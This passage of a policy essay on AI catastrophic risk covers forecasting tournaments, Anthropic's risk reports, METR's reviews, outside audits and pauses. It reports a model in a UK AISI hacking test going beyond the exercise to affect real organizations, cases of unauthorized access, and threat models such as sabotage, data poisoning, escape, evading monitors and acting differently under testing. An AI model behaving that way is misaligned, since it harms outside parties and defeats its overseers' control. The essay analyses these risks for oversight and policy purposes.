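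The two groups' forecasts in the last row of the table are similar, but "severe harm" covers extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group placed most of the risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the millennium. People making decisions now would draw very different conclusions from the two forecasts.

### How to measure a crux

The organizers looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all had answers due by 2030.

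A good crux needs an uncertain answer and a large effect on someone's beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7 percent. On average, she expects it to move by

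0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

This simple average treats a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as trivial, although it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used logarithms. If an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the information gained is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of the question is the average gain over its possible answers. For Alice, with logarithms to base 10, this is

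0.35 × *D*(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × *D*(0.157, 0.20) ≈ 0.0045.

If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, she could expect to gain 0.217. The question about self-copying AI is therefore worth about 2 percent as much as certainty, similar to the best questions for the concerned group as a whole. When each participant could pick their own best question, the median value was about 5 percent for the concerned group and 10 percent for the skeptics.

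Skeptics cannot expect large changes in their forecasts, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones. Someone at 0.1 percent can't also think there is more than a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent. One participant noticed he was breaking this rule. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upward, so he concluded that his forecast was already too low and raised it tenfold.

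### The questions that mattered

The question most likely to bring the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
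|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a catastrophe if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15 percent chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5 percent. Combining the two gives about 22 percent, so the expected gap in 2030 is

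0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points.

The best question in the project would therefore narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by about one point. Nearly all of that comes from the case where testers find none of these abilities and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If testers do find them, the two will disagree more than before.

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would say their own estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent, but the median skeptic would not change theirs. Some familiar topics mattered to neither group, such as whether the US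 economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year or whether the government would require testing before release.

People can also agree on a fact and disagree about what it implies. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in one year, ten of the 22 would consider a catastrophe more likely, because they would infer that AI was very powerful. Eight would consider it less likely, mostly because they would infer that humans were keeping that power under control. Anyone using cruxes should therefore ask participants in advance how they would interpret each answer.

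### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
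|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal had been 2035 and the specialists' 2030. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025.

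On each test, the specialists gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of AI progress, but the four results are not independent evidence, since a single trend of faster progress could explain them all. They also don't directly test whether AI will kill anyone. Still, the skeptics' case rested partly on the expectation that progress would be slow. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070. Specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, so the groups would still disagree widely.

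Across all subjects, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about extinction, so it gives little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

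More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 1 percent and specialists at 9 percent. In September 2025 the institute also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. Unlike a single tournament, repeated forecasts can show whether people revise their views when events surprise them.

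### Whether anyone can score a forecast of extinction

Even waiting until 2100 would not settle the argument. Suppose someone starts out undecided between the skeptics' final estimate of 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, that person's confidence in the skeptics should rise only from 50 to about 56 percent.

Reciprocal scoring gives results sooner, but it measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts rather than events. Participants who did better at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The median was 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI specialists, compared with 3 percent among all of them, though the top fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time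 discussing forecasts with each other. The method may therefore reward people for knowing their colleagues, and there is not yet enough evidence that it identifies people who are right about the distant future.

The wording of a question may affect forecasts more than any argument does. In a separate survey of the public, the organizers found that estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on specialists and superforecasters. Anyone who collects such estimates could check by asking half of the participants for odds and the other half for percentages.

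*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, objects to asking for a single probability. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A single number would hide how much of that range comes from ignorance. CSET argues that ignorance is also the main source of uncertainty about AI, and recommends methods that report both ends of the range.

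### Who took part

The participants were not a fair sample of informed opinion. About 42 percent of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Williams says the biological specialists were probably more worried than their field as a whole. In the smaller project, the organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.1 and 25 percent mostly reflects that choice, and neither number represents what experts in general think.

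The skeptics also had reason to distrust the judges of some cruxes. For example, experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether a theoretical solution to the alignment problem existed by 2030. A yes would cut the concerned side's median estimate from 25 to 2 percent and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. Cruxes should work better if both sides accept the judges, or if the answer is a measurement that needs little judgment.

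### What to do with a disagreement that lasts

A decision-maker who averages two estimates as far apart as 0.12 and 20 percent gets a number that no one in the argument believed and that depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Rosenberg and colleagues did for the answers to cruxes, gives 1.7 percent. With 8 billion people at stake, the expected toll is about 800 million deaths by the first method and 140 million by the second.

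It is usually better to compare both estimates with a limit set in advance. If the limit is one in a million, even the skeptics' estimate exceeds it more than a thousandfold, and the decision doesn't require knowing who is right. Several skeptics saw it this way. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. If the limit is 1 percent, the decision depends on which group is right, and the decision-maker has to choose whom to trust or wait for better evidence.

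The two sides' failure to converge suggests that another round of explaining the same arguments would achieve little, and that the money would be better spent on tests of dangerous abilities. But the tests might not bring the two sides much closer, and a company that promised to wait for agreement could wait forever.

Both projects also asked for overall forecasts, which include each person's guess about how governments and companies will behave. Williams lists this as a limitation and suggests asking forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies. A company deciding whether to release a model would need two such forecasts, one for releasing it with the planned safeguards and one for holding it back. Two people who disagree completely about the danger by 2100 might still agree about how much a particular safeguard would reduce it.

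## Independent risk assessment at AI companies

AI companies assess their own models without waiting for forecasters to agree, decide whether the danger is acceptable, and sometimes let outsiders check their reasoning. The collider laboratories similarly produced the safety cases for experiments they wanted to run. But an AI company has to repeat its assessment several times a year, for models its staff are already using, and without well-tested physics to rule out dangers.

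### What the companies publish

Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and another for models that automate AI research. The collider reviewers never had such standards stated in advance. But the thresholds describe what a model can do, not what probability of disaster is acceptable, and the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report set out new wording for both thresholds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

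When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model. A risk report covers all of a company's models together, including those it keeps for its own staff. Anthropic first tried the format in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Other Anthropic employees and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, each reviewed the pilot.

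### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers models up to July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff would use. One section is about whether such models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means doing things, other than by honest mistake, that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report discusses eight ways a model could cause one, including by sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping from the company's computers.

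Anthropic divided misalignment into three types and estimated the expected harm from each as

chance that it exists × harm it could do × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
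| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Much of the case also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. For example, they are poor at working through hard problems without writing down their reasoning, so a complicated plot should leave traces. Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. The arguments are therefore less independent than they look, a weakness Kent had also found in the case for the Brookhaven collider.

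In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". Mowshowitz notes that the company later rated it "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought its claims implied a very low risk. CERN, by contrast, gave more confident assurances from one document to the next.

Ratings in words are hard to compare with a limit. One reader might take a "very unlikely" chance of widespread misalignment to mean 1 in 1,000, and a "somewhat likely" chance that the safeguards would catch it to mean 80 percent. The chance that misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards would then be 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02 percent. Another reader might choose 5 percent and 55 percent, which gives 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2 percent. The two results differ by a factor of more than 100, and neither includes the size of the harm.

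### Why METR agreed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes and altered none of their conclusions.

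Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is a respectable reason, but it will not hold indefinitely. The physics that made a dangerous strangelet unlikely at Brookhaven would be the same ten years later, whereas a model's successor may be able to do things the model could not. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

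Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. That is a serious criticism of a safety case. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is low. If Anthropic's methods would always give "low" when that is true, but would also give it 70 percent of the time when the risk is higher, then the rating should raise the reader's confidence only to

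0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 85 percent.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated research part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's checks for misalignment were.

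In both May and October, the reviewers agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it. Their agreement gives people outside the company some reassurance, but those people must rely on METR's judgment and cannot repeat the reasoning as a physicist could repeat the calculations about white dwarfs.

### What the public could not read

For the public report, Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring. METR saw examples in the private version that led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore tend to be too confident in the safeguards.

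According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog on security, Anthropic kept the details secret because it wanted them out of search engines and training data, where future models might learn them. The earlier disputes had no such reason for secrecy, because hazards like strangelets could not learn from a published report. The blog also reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This exercise was close to the red team that Calogero had wanted for colliders.

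METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Most of the METR team judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

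*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this subject. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, it also seemed plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would want to check whether a threshold has been reached, and on that point the published wording was firmer than the private wording.

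### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays

METR's access and editorial freedom varied a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

| METR's work | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
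| Pace of research, November | The private report, scores for unreleased models, training data on progress, interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |

METR (2026) states that Anthropic did not pay for the September evaluation. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the company's cooperation. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, although METR received more than it had expected and kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

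Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that six METR staff began working this way in October, with company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

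*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The bank comparison fails on this last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which is more than the collider laboratories got from the panels they appointed. METR's independence so far has depended on how both parties behave, and the pressure on them will grow if a finding threatens a product launch.

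For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. An assessor that examines all four companies can notice when one lacks a precaution that the others have.

The US government now wants outside audits to become routine. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with accountants. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first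 auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that there is much to audit yet. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists who do not profit from faster progress could judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

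Unlike METR, the European Commission does not need an invitation to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate them, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026). The law also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluations, so the company would neither choose nor employ them. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers testing before release, and it is unclear how far the rules apply to a system that a company never sells, such as Model 2.

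### A safety case without cosmic rays

Physicists could point to the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays, but there is no comparable natural record for advanced AI systems. The closest substitute in Anthropic's report is the company's experience with its earlier models, which it cites as evidence that widespread hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones.

That argument has the same weakness as the lunar one, which depended on how closely natural collisions resembled the collider's. Anthropic has to decide whether earlier models are similar enough to Mythos 5, and it lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. It also lists a problem physicists never faced, which is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

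Risk assessments go out of date sooner when the technology develops as quickly as AI does. The Brookhaven panel could publish one report for a machine that would run for a decade. METR's October review came out more than three months after the period it covered, so readers had to extrapolate to the models in use by then.

AI researchers also don't agree that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, as the forecasting projects showed. If the more worried forecasters are right, the risk is unacceptable whether or not the safety argument contains a subtle error. But a company that reports a low risk has to show that its argument is reliable enough to support that rating.

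### Failures small enough to study

Unlike the physicists, AI companies can run a model thousands of times, release it to a few people first, and learn from failures that do limited damage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left its internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Under the same conditions, the true rate probably lies between about 10 and 36 percent. Nobody could measure a comparable rate for strangelets. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

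The records are also far better than those on laboratory infections. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of some 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

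The episode is a good argument for outside review, since Anthropic found evidence it had previously overlooked while preparing for one. It also shows that a company can have a record of a failure for months without noticing it. For this reason, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice something worse. The wider search relied on Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, so any blind spot the models share could have affected both the behavior and the search for it.

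Someone still has to interpret the findings. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms that includes this one, along with Amodei's response, in which he conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was by October, has an obvious interest in the milder interpretation.

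Staged release helps less against misalignment than against misuse. Giving a new model to a small group of customers can reveal ways of misusing it before millions of people have access. But Anthropic considers a catastrophe from misalignment much more likely to begin inside the company, where models help write code and train their successors. Staff are usually the first users, so the first stage of a release may be the most dangerous for this kind of risk.

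### The call for a Compton figure

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly advanced system. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton and the wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere. He told the *Guardian* that feeling good about safety was not enough, and hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international rules.

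Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) showed what part of such a calculation might look like in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and rated both sides as chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>400/400</sup>) ≈ 9 percent.

A given rating gap may matter more or less in oversight than in chess, so "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured how ratings changed with general ability in four oversight games. These included a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. The paper also modeled chains in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. When the final system was rated 400 points above the first overseer, the highest success rate in any of the games was about 52 percent. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper,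 estimated the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humans losing control of Earth, at above 90 percent.

Unlike the figure attributed to Compton, the success rates were measured, but only in games. Using them to estimate the chance of losing control of the world requires assumptions about how companies would supervise such systems and what the systems would try to do.

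Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject such figures as a basis for government action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, but events this rare provide no way to test whose judgment is good. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

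Critics of expert risk estimates are right that a government should not license or forbid a model because one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 0.2 percent. But their objection applies equally to reassuring estimates. A company that calls the risk low is also judging an event without past cases or a tested theory, and companies act on that judgment every time they deploy a new model.

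The probability of a narrow event is easier to defend than that of a whole catastrophe. A company could secretly plant 300 attempts at sabotage in its models' ordinary work and count how many its monitors miss. If they missed none, the company could be 95 percent confident that the miss rate for attempts of that kind was below 1 percent, and an outside auditor could repeat the test on the next model. The test would also address METR's complaint about methods that might not detect a higher risk. It could not establish how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted or how much damage one success would do, both of which a Compton figure would require.

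## Pauses and permission to proceed at AI companies

Auditors can report that an AI model is dangerous, but somebody else has to stop the work. Companies could pause together, as molecular biologists did in 1974, or one company could pause alone. A board, a senior manager or a government could also refuse permission for a particular model. Since 2023, people have called for all of these and tried a few.

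### From an open letter to a proposed ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, so promising to pause would have required little change at first. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competing company, xAI, in July.

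Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but the letter also proposed writing shared safety rules and having outside experts audit them, and neither required a more capable model.

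In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. Senator Bernie Sanders later took up the idea in Congress. By September 2026 there was no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

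In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown.

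### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided to slow down slightly on its own, by delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

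Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

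The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can use the six weeks to run smaller experiments and find better training methods, so the next model may start late but improve faster. The estimate also depends on a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody can yet check against events. The forecasters think the figure is slightly too low.

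Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated by | What it delays | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, research continues | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
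| 14-day wait after each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day wait has more effect than the six-week delay because the company would repeat it with every new model. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop rather than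 slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

These estimates measure only how much later the danger arrives, but the delay's value also depends on what people working on safety find in the meantime. Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for the danger, and 100 people working on safety for six weeks add up to about 11 years of one person's work.

### The conditions that made earlier pauses hold

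The recombinant DNA pause held partly because the field was small. That condition is easier to meet in AI, where perhaps a dozen companies in the world can train a model near the frontier. But these companies compete for the same customers, and any one that refuses to stop can continue the work despite the others' pause, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse. Antitrust law also limits agreements between competitors to restrict output. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

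The government would also have to deal with China, because Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty could bind both countries, but each would want proof that the other was complying. So far they have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't restrain either country. The AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

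AI companies also have no common funder like the NIH. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the company's share price rose 15.9 percent, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although one day's price can have many causes.

The supply of chips is the closest thing to a replacement for the shared funder. Frontier companies need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and very few firms can make them, so a government could require a license for large purchases and withhold it from companies that break a pause. This would work slowly, because companies could keep using the chips they already had. Some chips would also reach companies without a license. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted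 to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. By preserving the American lead, the bills might make it easier for American companies to slow down, but they would not require any of them to do so.

Insurers could also take on part of a funder's role if the law required companies to have cover before they trained or released a model. An insurer that thought a model unsafe could refuse to cover it or charge more. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The premium would have to be at least $1 billion a year, which might make a company reconsider. But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, and a worse disaster might leave nobody to claim. Compulsory insurance therefore suits accidents that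 harm a company's customers or neighbors better than those that threaten everyone.

The biologists' letter named two types of experiment, but it is much harder to say which AI work should stop. Pretraining is easy to identify, but the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that stopping it alone achieves little. A rule against using new models for "capabilities research" covers more of the important work, but it is hard to apply because engineers already use AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, and the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit leaves less room for argument, because an inspector can count chips more easily than judge what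 a model might do.

Verification is also difficult. A biologist who broke the moratorium would eventually have wanted to publish the result, whereas an AI company can keep a model for its own use. Under the post that quoted Amodei's announcement, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the next stage as usual. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators working inside the company could expose one more reliably, and Amodei's September essay calls their presence the key step in verifying any such commitment. They would need to see which training runs were under way, not only the company's reports about finished models.

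An end date is the easiest condition to copy. The 2023 letter had one, and Anthropic has a provisional one in January. But Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, so the company decides both how much progress is enough and whether it has made that much. The 2025 statement has no end date. A ban that lasts until scientists broadly agree could go on indefinitely, like the one proposed for mirror life, which makes it harder for a company expecting large profits to accept.

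### Who inside a company can stop a release

At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the most capable models and makes recommendations to management. Since September 2024, a committee of the board has also had authority to delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a designated senior manager have decided whether to proceed, and they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before they do. At both companies, the people who can stop a model know it better than any outside regulator could, but they are not independent because they have a stake in the company's success.

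The companies have also loosened their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version of its framework no longer promises to do so regardless of what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies can argue that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. But the changes weaken the frameworks in exactly the situation they were meant for, when a company has to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors.

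Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised from its share sale, so embarrassment probably deters violations more than the fines do. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

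### Bills that would require permission

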